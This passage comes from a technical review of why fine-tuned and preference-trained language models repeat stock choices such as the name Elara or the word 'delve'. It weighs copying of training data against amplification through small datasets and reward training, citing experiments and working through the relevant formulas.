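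Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, applied a similar method to preference data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo 3's SFT examples and grouped related features of its answers into clusters. For each cluster, they measured the difference in how often it appeared in the better and worse answers of Olmo 3's preference pairs, and used that difference to forecast how the model would change. After DPO, the forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). Forecasts for particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%, partly because many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

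In some pairs the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request, and the model's safety score fell after DPO, which the developers presumably didn't intend.

An R² of 0.9 is impressive for a forecast made from the data alone, but it doesn't show that the model reproduced the imbalances at their original size. R² measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep it is. If DPO had made every difference five times as large, the forecasts would have fit just as well.

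Another experiment by Bhalla and colleagues suggests that the enlargement can be considerable. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the SFT prompts to mention goblins. For 5% of the preference prompts, they wrote new pairs in which only the better answer mentioned goblins. The resulting model discussed goblins in 50% of its answers to standard test questions. If the altered prompts were typical of the dataset, copying the SFT examples would have produced a rate of about 5%.

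That is an amplification factor of about 10, which is strong evidence against the idea that copying explains everything. It is weaker evidence against the idea that SFT copies, because DPO also pushed the model towards goblins by making the answer with goblins the preferred one in every altered pair. The 50% figure doesn't separate the effects of the two stages.

### Two versions of Olmo 3 with different data

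The Tülu 3 cases each concern a single habit. If models copy their data, the overall variety of their answers should also depend on how varied the training examples are. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined this in 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training. They tested the checkpoints on 15 tasks, from arithmetic and summaries to stories and contested moral questions.

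The comparison uses two model lineages, both trained with SFT, DPO and RL in that order. The reasoning version was trained on about 2.3 million examples generated by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The instruction-following version was trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.

For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6. They used a separate model to convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, then averaged the distance between all pairs of vectors. The result, called semantic diversity, is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing. On average, SFT removed 62% of the pretrained model's diversity in the reasoning lineage but only 38% in the instruction-following lineage.

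The table gives the share of the pretrained model's diversity that remained after each stage. The lower two rows are averages of Karouzos and colleagues' results for four sets of open-ended prompts: general instructions, story ideas, contested questions and real user requests.

| Lineage and tasks | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, all 15 tasks | 38% | 34% | 38% |
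| Instruction-following, all 15 tasks | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reasoning, open-ended prompts | 40% | 36% | 39% |
| Instruction-following, open-ended prompts | 44% | 35% | 33% |

The gap after SFT would be expected if models copy their fine-tuning data, since two teachers offer a narrower range of answers than many sources do. However, the instruction-following version started its SFT from the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of its diversity, rather than from the pretrained model. The 38% is therefore the loss that remained after a second round of SFT, which must have restored some of the diversity.

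This complicates the comparison, but the recovery itself supports the copying view. A second round of SFT, on broader data, made the model's answers more varied, when it should have narrowed them further if SFT always had a narrowing effect. Some of the new variety could be mistakes, though, because wrong answers to a mathematics problem vary more than right ones. The finished reasoning model solves 93% of the problems in a set of school arithmetic, and the finished instruction-following model solves 80%.

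The recovery is also small where defaults matter most. The two lineages differ by only 4 percentage points on the open-ended prompts after SFT, and the instruction-following version is less varied than the reasoning version on real user requests. The large gap in the average comes mainly from mathematics, summaries, factual questions and predicting program output. For stories, SFT left the reasoning version with 44% of the original diversity and the instruction-following version with 51%. Broader data may make stories more varied, but these figures suggest a modest benefit at most.

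The Allen Institute built the two lineages as products, not as an experiment, and they differ in more than the number of teachers. The instruction-following data includes examples of calling external software and leaves out the written reasoning, and its preference data has additional kinds of pairs. The paper's abstract states that data composition determines the loss of diversity, but the body says only that the two vary together, which fits the evidence better. A cleaner test would start from one checkpoint and change only the number of teachers.

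Karouzos and colleagues did examine one of these differences. Writing out the reasoning before the answer might itself make the answers more alike, so they had the reasoning models answer without it. Diversity did not recover on most tasks, as they report, but their detailed results show that it rose on all three kinds of summary. For summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the pretrained model's 0.353. Suppressing the reasoning also made the summaries much worse, so at least some of the added variety is probably poor writing. Diversity hardly changed for general instructions and contested questions, so the narrowing there seems to come from what the model has learned.

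The finished models are harder to explain by copying. The two lineages were 24 percentage points apart after SFT, but they ended up with 38% and 34% of the original diversity. DPO removed much of the diversity that the instruction-following version had regained, while the reasoning version had little left to lose. When asked for stories, the pretrained model produced the equivalent of 6.9 different ones in 16 answers, and either finished model produced about 2.6. The reasoning version's stories became more similar even though its vocabulary became more varied.

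Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data determines when a model loses its diversity and how sharply, but not how much remains at the end. If they are right, collecting examples from more teachers would only delay the loss, and developers would need to change the training method as well. But the lineages are not independent, because one started from the other's SFT checkpoint and both took their preference-training prompts from the same pool. Their similar end points could result from this shared data as easily as from a limit that holds whatever the data.

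## The view that training on small datasets exaggerates what is common

With enough examples and steps, cross-entropy training teaches a model to reproduce the token frequencies in its data. But fine-tuning data often contains few examples of any one kind of request, and developers may stop training before the model has fitted them all. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that such training exaggerates what is common. Whether it does depends on how quickly the model learns common and rare tokens, and on how much it has learned when training stops.

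### Why the model learns the common name first

The loss on a name is the logarithm of the sum of e^(score) over the whole vocabulary, minus the name's own score. Raising a token's score slightly therefore does two things. It increases the sum, in proportion to the token's current probability, and it reduces the loss directly if that token is the one in the text. Averaged over the training examples, the push on a token's score is

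push = data rate − model's current probability

In the invented dataset of 1,000 stories, Elara has a data rate of 6% and each of the 94 other names has a rate of 1%. Suppose the model starts by giving all 95 names the same probability, 1.05%. The push on Elara is then 0.06 − 0.0105 = 0.0495, and the push on each other name is 0.01 − 0.0105 = −0.0005. Before rounding, the push on Elara is 94 times as large as any other, so the model learns about that name first.

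The probability of "Elara" rises from 1.05% towards 6%, the name's frequency in the training data, and the increases shrink as it gets closer. Stopping early would leave Elara below that frequency and the other names slightly above theirs, so this isn't yet exaggeration.

The outcome is different if the model starts with many more possible names, as a pretrained model does. Suppose it gives 10,000 names equal probability, and 95 of them appear in the stories. Each name starts at 0.01%, so the pushes almost equal the data rates, which are 0.06 for Elara and 0.01 for each of the other 94. By the time Elara's score has risen by 3, the others have risen by only 0.5. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so Elara's probability has grown about 20-fold and the others' about 1.6-fold. Elara is now 12 times as likely as each of the other names, although it is only 6 times as common in the stories. This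 ratio keeps growing until Elara's probability approaches 6%, and the rarer names reach 1% only if training continues long after that.

When the ratio reaches 12, Elara's probability is still only 0.2%. Early stopping can therefore exaggerate Elara's lead over the rarer names in the fine-tuning data without raising the share of heroines named Elara above 6%. That fits one feature of Olmo 3's output, where Elara's lead over Elias is much wider than in the training stories. But it doesn't explain an amplification factor above 1, unless a low sampling temperature then widens the lead.

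Real training is more complicated than this calculation. The scores of different names depend on shared weights, and developers mostly use optimizers such as Adam, which take relatively larger steps for weights with small gradients. Those larger steps should help the scores of rare names catch up.

### Whether an early lead lasts

Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, reach a stronger conclusion by looking inside the network. They study transformers that recommend products or videos by predicting a user's next choice from the earlier ones. Their analysis covers a single attention head, the component that decides how much weight each earlier item receives. Early in training, the expected change in the vector that represents an item is approximately

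(learning rate / √d) × item's frequency × (item's typical context − average context)

where d is the length of the vectors. The speed at which the head learns an item is thus proportional to the item's frequency. Softmax then exponentiates the difference, and a common item can end up with more attention, relative to a rare one, than their frequencies would justify.

The proof assumes that all items start with the same vector, that the training examples are independent, and that the loss rewards attention to the right item as a stand-in for predicting it. But the conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that later training does not fully cancel the early lead. Han and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that developers usually stop training when the average loss stops improving, and rare items contribute little to that average. This is plausible, given how little the loss rises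 when Elara's share doubles. But it remains an assumption, and the same paper proves that a fully fitted model reproduces the frequencies in each context, as in the copying view.

The formula also explains stock names poorly, because its last factor is zero if an item's typical context is the same as the average context. In the invented dataset, the text before the heroine's name gives no clue to which name will follow, so the factor is zero for every name and the analysis predicts no amplification. An open request such as "tell me a story" is close to this case, so the theory is weakest for the prompts that reveal defaults.

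*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about whole answers. In what it calls "gradient starvation", common, easy tokens such as stock phrases use up the training before the model learns the rarer tokens that carry the reasoning. The proposed remedy is to give tokens different weights in the loss. This is a position paper, and it argues for starvation without measuring it. Its account is also hard to reconcile with the formula for the push, because the push falls to almost nothing once the model predicts a token with near certainty, so common tokens can dominate only the start of training.

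### What a small sample does without any help from training

The calculations so far assume that the 1,000 stories have exactly the right proportions. A small dataset usually doesn't, because some names turn up more often than they should by chance. Skobelev and colleagues work out the effect for the simplest possible model, a table that counts how often each answer occurs in one context and copies those frequencies. If the population has N effective choices and the table contains n examples,

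expected collision ratio = 1 + (N − 1)/n

The invented stories have 77 effective names. If those stories were the population, a random sample of 1,000 would give a ratio of 1.08, which is hardly noticeable. A sample of 50 would give a ratio of 2.5, so two answers would match two and a half times as often as they should, because some names would appear two or three times in the sample and many wouldn't appear at all.

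Small datasets can produce repetition this way, but this differs from the exaggeration that Klypa and Cherednichenko describe. The table copies its training data perfectly, so the amplification factor measured against that data is 1. The distortion came from sampling. The favoured name would also change from one sample to the next, so the formula can explain why a model has some default but not why the default is Elara.

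Small excesses can build up over a long text. With 100 equally likely options and 1,000 examples for each context, the ratio is 1.099 for one choice and compounds to about 112 over 50 choices. Skobelev and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, since a neural network shares what it learns between contexts and doesn't need 1,000 examples of each.

### The case that fine-tuning has no fixed direction

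For real networks, Skobelev and colleagues split the average difference between the model's collision probability and the population's into three parts:

expected gap = variance + squared bias + alignment

Variance measures how much the learned probabilities differ between training runs on different samples. The bias for each answer is its average learned probability minus its true probability, and squared bias is the sum of the squares of these biases. Alignment is twice the sum, over all answers, of the true probability times the bias. Variance and squared bias can only make a model more repetitive, while alignment can make it more or less repetitive. Alignment is negative when the model gives too little probability to the common answers.

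The invented stories, treated again as the population, illustrate all three. Their true collision probability is 0.013.

| Fitted model | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Collision probability | Ratio to the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a random sample of 50 stories | 0.0197 | 0 | 0 | 0.0327 | 2.5 |
| Gives Elara 12% in every run | 0 | 0.0036 | 0.0060 | 0.0226 | 1.7 |
| Gives all 95 names equally often | 0 | 0.0025 | −0.0049 | 0.0105 | 0.8 |

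The last row is the starting point from the first calculation, before any training on the stories. Such a model is too varied, and would still be if its training stopped early. So too little data or training does not necessarily cause repetition.

Skobelev and colleagues tested this in three experiments. The first used two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew, so that they could measure every term. For each language they trained 10,000 small transformers, 100 at each of 100 dataset sizes. In one language the models started from random weights and trained on between 32,000 and 1 million sequences. Their output was too varied at the smallest sizes and too repetitive at most of the others. In the other language the models started with a preference for 32 common tokens. After training on 500 sequences, their collision probability averaged about 4.5 times the true value.

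Both directions occurred, as the theory allows, but repetition was more common. Even where alignment added to repetition in the second language, alignment accounted for at most 31% of the gap. The rest came from variance and squared bias. A large variance means that different runs favour different tokens. This could explain why the names in Hamilton and Mimno's stories differ from model to model, but not why all four models share the lighthouse.

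In the second experiment, four language models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from three opinion surveys: the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group, and the researchers compared the model's probabilities with the answers of at least 60 people from that group. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four models came within 10% of the correct value on all three surveys.

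Three thousand examples is surprisingly few, since the General Social Survey part of the experiment covered 376 questions. That amounts to about eight answers per question, spread over many demographic groups. The models came close to the human answers in distribution as well as in overall variety. With all the training data, their answer distributions typically differed from the human ones by 6 to 11 percentage points, down from between 32 and 76 (measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of percentages).

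The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, provides the study's best evidence for exaggeration. Its median ratio on the General Social Survey was 0.99 before fine-tuning, which is almost exactly right. Training on small sets of human answers raised the ratio to as much as 2.22, leaving the model with less than half of its original effective choices. Larger sets brought it back to 0.99. The ratio also rose on the other two surveys, to 1.39 and 1.34. The training answers came from people rather than a language model with its own skewed defaults, so small datasets evidently can make a well-calibrated model repetitive. The three models that were already repetitive stayed close to their starting ratios when trained on the smallest sets.

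In the third experiment, the same four models learned from accepted Python solutions in CodeNet, a collection of programming-contest problems, and then wrote 32 programs for each problem. The researchers compared the programs by their structure. For problems with enough usable programs both before and after training, the two Gemma models' ratios fell from 1.04 and 1.64 to 0.97, while the two Qwen models' ratios rose from 0.74 and 0.84 to 0.92 and 1.00. Fine-tuning thus corrected excess variety as well as repetition. Some of that excess may have been mistakes, because the human programs had all solved the problem while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Before training, only 13.5% of one Qwen model's attempts were valid Python.

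### How much the theory guarantees

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the population to the model. If the divergence goes to zero, so does the difference, and a model that fits its data well enough must have about the right variety.

"Well enough" is a strict condition, though. In the invented dataset, a divergence of 0.01 raises the loss on the name by only 0.2%. Its square root is 0.1, so the theorem allows a collision probability of up to 0.113 where the true value is 0.013, which would reduce 77 effective names to about nine. The actual risk is much smaller. If all the error were excess probability for Elara, a divergence of 0.01 would mean a share of about 10% and a collision probability of 0.019. That is still an amplification factor of 1.7, and few developers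 would find the loss suspicious.

The guarantee gets weaker for long texts because the divergence adds up over the tokens. For a story of 800 tokens, it rules something out only if the average divergence per token is below 1/800. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is uninformative for their CodeNet programs. When they checked a tighter version of the limit on single tokens in one of the artificial languages, the typical error was 14% of the maximum, but the worst was 98%.

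A more basic limitation is that the model converges to the source of its fine-tuning data. In the surveys, that source was a human population, so more data made the models' answers more like people's. If another language model wrote the stories and named 6% of its heroines Elara, a larger set of its stories would bring the new model closer to 6%. More data therefore helps anyone who can collect thousands of varied human answers. With more synthetic data, the new model would copy its source accurately instead of exaggerating it, which may still leave a strong default.

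### Miscalibrated token probabilities

The work discussed so far compares a model with its training data or with a population. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead examines which parts of a model's token distribution prevent it from giving answers that are both varied and valid. In one example, GPT-5.5 repeatedly gave Valparaíso, Chile, when asked to name a random city.

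They blame two faults. The first is in the shape of the distribution, where a few valid tokens receive most of the probability and the many other valid ones receive very little. The second is in the order, where valid tokens don't reliably rank above invalid ones. Raising the temperature moves probability away from the most likely tokens, but much of it goes to invalid ones.

The researchers measured the order by taking the beginning of a text, adding each candidate next token in turn, letting the model complete the text greedily, and having another language model judge whether the result was acceptable. In a story by a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, valid tokens still appeared far down a list of 80,000. A filter such as top-p therefore has to exclude good continuations or admit bad ones. This problem gets worse as the text gets longer. If a filter keeps 90% of the valid continuations at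 each of 20 points in a story, only 12% of the valid stories remain possible. Across nine sizes of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, larger models ranked the tokens only slightly better.

These findings suggest that the problem lies in the probabilities the model has learned, not in the sampling software. They support the exaggeration view less than they might appear to, because Banayeeanzade and colleagues define perfect diversity as giving every valid answer equally often. A model that named 6% of its heroines Elara because 6% of the heroines in its training data had that name would fall short of this standard. Equal probabilities are a reasonable standard when a model is asked for a random city, but in stories, a peaked distribution could come either from exaggerating the training data or from copying data that was already peaked.

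### Tests with known training data

Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, came closer to separating the two. They used 55 short passages in which about 40 people had guessed the next word at each point, giving 2,687 contexts. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on all the guesses for each context and another on only the most common guess. They measured how far each copy's words were from the human guesses in passages it had not seen, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

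For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the distance fell from 0.812 to 0.563 with the most common guess and to 0.499 with all the guesses. The less common guesses had a clear effect, which would be unlikely if training on a small dataset simply suppressed them. They made almost no difference for the much smaller GPT-2, whose distance was 0.556 with the most common guess and 0.550 with all the guesses.

Mistral seems close to the best possible score, since two halves of the human guesses differed from each other by 0.443, but its real shortfall is probably larger. Each half contained only about 20 guesses, and small samples differ more by chance. The distance also doesn't measure whether the remaining errors favour common words, as they would if training exaggerated what is common.

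Another way to test this view is to repeat the training. If each round of fine-tuning exaggerated a trait by even 10%, 20 rounds would multiply it almost sevenfold. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a trait such as superstitious optimism, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the first model's answers, and repeated the cycle. Under supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trait mostly stayed constant or faded. With enough data, one trait persisted for 20 cycles without growing.

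The exceptions occurred with very little data. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples and each later one on 30 or 40. Adding two examples to the original 24 made the trait fade. When the experiment used free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials amplified a trait. When a trait grew under SFT, the model usually became less coherent, and one of the "lucky" models ended up writing little except emojis.

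This is good evidence that SFT does not generally strengthen whatever is in its training data. It is less relevant to stock names, because all the original examples displayed the trait and the researchers scored its intensity. A name that appears in 6% of stories is one of many names in the data, whereas superstitious optimism was in every answer, so the data contained no alternative to it.

### An experiment that would separate exaggeration from copying

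For a direct test, researchers could take a large set of stories and rename the heroines at random, using Elara in exactly 6% of the stories and each of 94 other names in 1%. Random assignment would ensure that nothing else in a story predicted the name, and fixing the proportions would remove sampling variation. A second set with Elena as the common name would show whether the pretrained model was already more likely to produce one of the names.

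They would then fine-tune copies of one pretrained model on sets of, say, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 stories, using SFT alone. A small dataset and a short training run are different possible causes, so each size would need several runs, some with the same number of training steps across sizes and others with the same number of passes through the data. Each model would then write about 5,000 stories in response to new open requests, at a temperature of 1, which is enough to distinguish a true rate of 6% from one of 7%.

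If SFT reproduces the frequencies in its training data, the common name's share should settle at 6% whatever the size of the dataset. If small datasets cause exaggeration, its share should rise above 6% in the smaller sets, at the expense of the rare names, and return to 6% as the data grows. If training stopped too early, the common name would be too far ahead of the other 94, but names from pretraining would still take up much of the total. If the share never exceeded 6%, the large amplification in Olmo's stories would have to come from unevenly distributed training examples or from a later stage of training.

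## The view that preference and reward training selects the defaults

Unlike SFT, preference training and RL set no target for how often a name should appear, so a favoured name can become much more common than it was in any dataset. The strongest argument for this view is that training amplifies the preferences of the people or models judging the answers, so a slight preference is enough, perhaps even one too slight for anyone to notice.

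### How training multiplies a small preference

These stages usually have two aims. One is to raise the average reward, which is the score that an answer receives. The other is to keep the model close to the reference model, a copy saved before the stage began. A penalty enforces the second aim. It equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models multiplied by a number β, the penalty strength. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the known solution to this problem:

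new probability = reference probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO aims for the same distribution but infers the rewards from the preference pairs. Only differences in reward matter. If one answer scores higher than another by d, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e^(d/β), a factor we can call the tilt.

Suppose a model has learned the name frequencies in the invented dataset perfectly, and a judge then gives a small bonus to stories with one particular name. If the bonus multiplies Elara's weight by ten, that weight rises from 0.06 to 0.6, while the other names still total 0.94, so Elara's share becomes 0.6/1.54 = 39%. If the bonus instead multiplies the weight of one of the 1% names by a hundred, that name's share becomes 1/1.99 = 50% and Elara's falls to 3%.

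| Tilt | Reward advantage needed | Share of a 6% name | Share of a 1% name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.7β | 11% | 2% |
| 10 | 2.3β | 39% | 9% |
| 100 | 4.6β | 86% | 50% |

A tenfold tilt requires a reward advantage of 0.23 when β is 0.1, but only 0.0023 when β is 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common. Few people would notice a difference of 0.0023 in a judge's scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

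### Concentration as the goal of the training

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that RL often makes answers repetitive even when it works perfectly, because its target distribution is concentrated. With a KL penalty strength of 0.001, an answer that scores 0.1 higher than an equally likely alternative ends up more than 10^43 times as likely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the repetition to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. Without a penalty, the best policy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time.

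*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that the penalty prevents collapse, which appears to contradict the previous result. The proof shows that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. Both results are correct, because an answer with a probability of 10^-43 meets that condition even though no user will ever see it.

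When all good answers get the same reward, as correct answers to a mathematics problem usually do, the formula keeps their ratios exactly as they were in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Elara would still be six times as likely as each of the other names. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as another cause of low diversity, but here RL only preserves an imbalance that an earlier stage created.

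In their own experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. The formula predicts that equal rewards will preserve the original ratio of 1s to 2s. However, in all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had already favoured. Chance is a likely explanation, since a number that the model happens to write more often also gets reinforced more often. If so, RL could produce a default that no judge prefers.

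Their remedy gives every answer above a quality threshold enough extra reward to cancel out its lower probability in the reference model, so that all good answers become equally likely. Many runs with this correction gave 1 and 2 about equally often.

The researchers also trained a small Qwen model on real chat requests, with another model scoring the answers. A standard RL method barely changed the average number of distinct answers per prompt, from 4.01 to 3.96, with a standard error of about 0.25 on each figure. A measure of diversity in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, while the variety of word sequences increased. These changes fall far short of the collapse that the formula allows, presumably because training stopped long before the optimum. The corrected rewards raised the number of distinct answers to as much as 4.62.

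### Whether people prefer the overused words

The argument depends on judges favouring the words that models overuse, of which "delve" is the best known. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) compared biomedical abstracts from 2020 and 2024 in the PubMed database, where "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words. It identified 21 words, including "underscores" and "intricate", that had risen sharply without an obvious reason and were more common in abstracts ChatGPT-3.5 wrote for about 10,000 of the 2020 papers than in scientists' abstracts.

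They looked for the cause mostly by elimination. The words were far less common in research abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts. They also weren't especially common in any national variety of English, which counted against a popular theory that "delve" came from Nigerian raters. But OpenAI has not published the example answers it used to fine-tune ChatGPT, so the words could still have come from those.

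Juzek and Ward also used per-word entropy to measure how predictable the abstracts were to two versions of Llama 2, with higher values meaning less predictable text. For the pretrained version, entropy was slightly higher on ChatGPT's abstracts than on human ones (1.633 against 1.616), while for the chat version it was lower (0.886 against 1.051). The chat version had gone through both SFT and training on human feedback, so either could be responsible for the difference.

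They then asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without them, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.174). They did disfavour abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT. The method also contributed, because the researchers had ChatGPT insert the words whether or not they suited the abstract.

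Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, improved on this design. They first had two versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the opening halves of 9,853 abstracts. One version was only pretrained, and the other had also received Meta's full post-training, including DPO. The post-trained version used "underscore" 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the pretrained version, and "nuanced" 51.4 times, compared with 0.6. It used 814 words significantly more often than the pretrained version, and 813 of them were also more common in its output than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

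The paper reports that use of "nuanced" rose by 8,342%. That percentage means little, because the starting rate of 0.6 per million amounts to only one or two uses in the whole sample, but a rise to more than a hundred uses is not due to chance. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of DPO. Juzek and Ward argue that instruction tuning is not known to cause overuse, yet SFT alone gave Tülu 3 the phrase "I hope it is correct".

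The second part of the study tested people's preferences directly. For each of 50 papers, Llama wrote 500 abstracts from the same keywords. Juzek and Ward discarded abstracts that were too long or too short or that contained notorious words such as "delve". They scored the remaining 8,710 by how heavily they used the words that post-training had made more common, then picked 30 pairs of similar length with the largest differences in score. The 400 participants came from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often recruit raters, and 90% were from Africa. Nearly half of the participants failed the attention checks or other quality controls, which left 4,039 ratings. Participants preferred the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

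This result is significant in a chi-square test (p < 0.01), but the test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs. The paper also reports a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It gives the same estimate, 0.524, and the reported z value implies a standard error of about 0.016. The preference is therefore only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which is weak evidence that people favour these words at all. When the high-scoring abstract contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time.

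If the preference is real, though, even one this small could shift a model's defaults substantially. Preference training commonly models the probability that one answer beats another as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in reward. A win rate of 52.4% corresponds to d = 0.096. With β at 0.1, that difference would multiply the odds of a favoured name by 2.6, raising its probability from 6% to 14%. With β at about 0.04, it would multiply the odds by ten. The abstracts in each pair differed in many words at once, so the effect on any single word would be smaller.

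### The preference for familiar text

Typicality bias would affect far more than a list of words. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model it by splitting the reward into two parts:

reward = true quality + α × log(reference probability)

A positive α means that judges prefer text that is already likely under the reference model. Putting this reward into the earlier formula raises the reference probability to the power 1 + α/β. Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to β/(α + β). If α equals β, the temperature is 0.5, and Elara's share rises from 6% to 28%.

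To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the answer to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability also got the higher helpfulness rating. The more probable answer tended to be rated more helpful, with an α of 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did. Going from one standard deviation below the average difference in likelihood to one above it raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

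They also examined four other preference datasets, one of which GPT-4 had labeled. The preferred answer was the more likely one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Skobelev and colleagues point out that more data of this kind wouldn't remove the bias, because even a perfect estimate of the judges' preferences would include it.

The evidence for a preference is much stronger here than in the "delve" experiment. But equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Predictable text may also be clearer, and a rater who finds clear answers more helpful is not obviously biased.

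A bias measured on whole answers is also hard to translate into an effect on a single name. The formula uses the log-probability of the complete answer, but the measured α applies to the average per token. Suppose a 200-token story mentions its heroine once. Replacing a name that has a 1% probability with Elara raises the average log-probability by only 0.009 and the reward by 0.005. The resulting tilt is 1.05 if β is 0.1, but about 165 if β is 0.001. The same measured bias could therefore have almost no effect on names or nearly eliminate the alternatives, depending on β.

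Typicality bias is a poor explanation for which names become defaults. Elara is rare in pretraining text, so judges who prefer text to which a pretrained model assigns high probability should favour more ordinary names. The bias could reinforce the use of Elara if SFT had already made the name common, or if the judge were a language model that had itself learned to treat the name as typical.

### Asking for several answers at once

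If training has only shifted the probabilities, a different request may still produce the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for, say, five stories and the probability of each. They reason that a repetitive model gives its most typical response to any request, and that the most typical response to a request for a distribution of responses is a varied list.

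In tests on poems, stories and jokes, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in meaning as asking for one answer at a time. When people rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), the average rose from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes and from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories. Nearly all of the gain for jokes came from requesting several at once, since a plain list without probabilities scored 2.93. Asking for probabilities helped more with stories, where the plain list scored only 2.76.

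In one example, the model had to continue the words "Without a goodbye". Asked directly, it wrote three stories that all began with a woman named Elara vanishing from her partner's bed. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about an email from a friend, the death of the last star, and a disc jockey who collapses in the middle of a song.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar split between what models can describe and what they do. When the prompts called for equally likely options, more than 94% of the calls returned the same one. For some prompts, the top option scored over 14 points higher than the next, making it more than a million times as likely, so no ordinary temperature setting would help. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that, for book reviews and code, simple changes to prompts or sampling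 were not enough to restore the missing variety.

### The stage at which stories lose their variety

If selection creates the defaults, the variety of a model's stories should fall mainly during preference training. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested this on OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B, two predecessors of Olmo 3. They chose 53 story ideas from WritingPrompts, each with at least 50 human stories, and had the models write 50 stories per idea after each stage of training. Pretrained models often fail to write a story, so the researchers gave them the first 20 tokens of a human story to continue.

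Both SFT and DPO reduced the variety of the model's stories, and DPO reduced it most. The difference was clearest in recall, which measures how much of the range of human stories the model's stories cover. The last stage, RL on tasks with checkable answers, had little effect. That fits the selection view, because a reward for correct mathematics does not favor one kind of story over another.

The borrowed openings themselves add variety, and some of them probably name a character, so the experiment is weak evidence about stock names. The models were also all small. But other work has produced similar results. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After preference training, all the sampled answers had essentially the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy.

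Other models lose more diversity at SFT. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and found that it fell from 45.4% in the pretrained model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. Each stage roughly halved diversity, but SFT caused the larger drop in percentage points. With verbalized sampling, diversity stayed at around 30% throughout, so the model could still produce much of the variety that was missing from its responses to direct requests. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 lost most of its diversity at SFT, and Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO then slightly increased it on three mathematics and coding tasks.

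Selection during preference training can't explain a loss of variety that happened before it. Even when the loss happens during DPO, judges may not have preferred the answers that survived. If the better answers all come from one larger model, as in the preference data for Olmo 3's reasoning version, DPO can teach that model's habits, which is closer to copying than to selecting the answers judges like.

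### Where the selected pattern comes from

Reward training can only strengthen a pattern that the model already has some chance of producing. The tilt multiplies the reference probability, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. A name with a probability of one in a million would need a millionfold tilt to reach 50%. With β at 0.001, that takes a reward advantage of only 0.014. But RL scores only the answers that the model writes, so it can't reward a name that never comes up, and a name this rare has a 1% chance of appearing even once in 10,000 stories.

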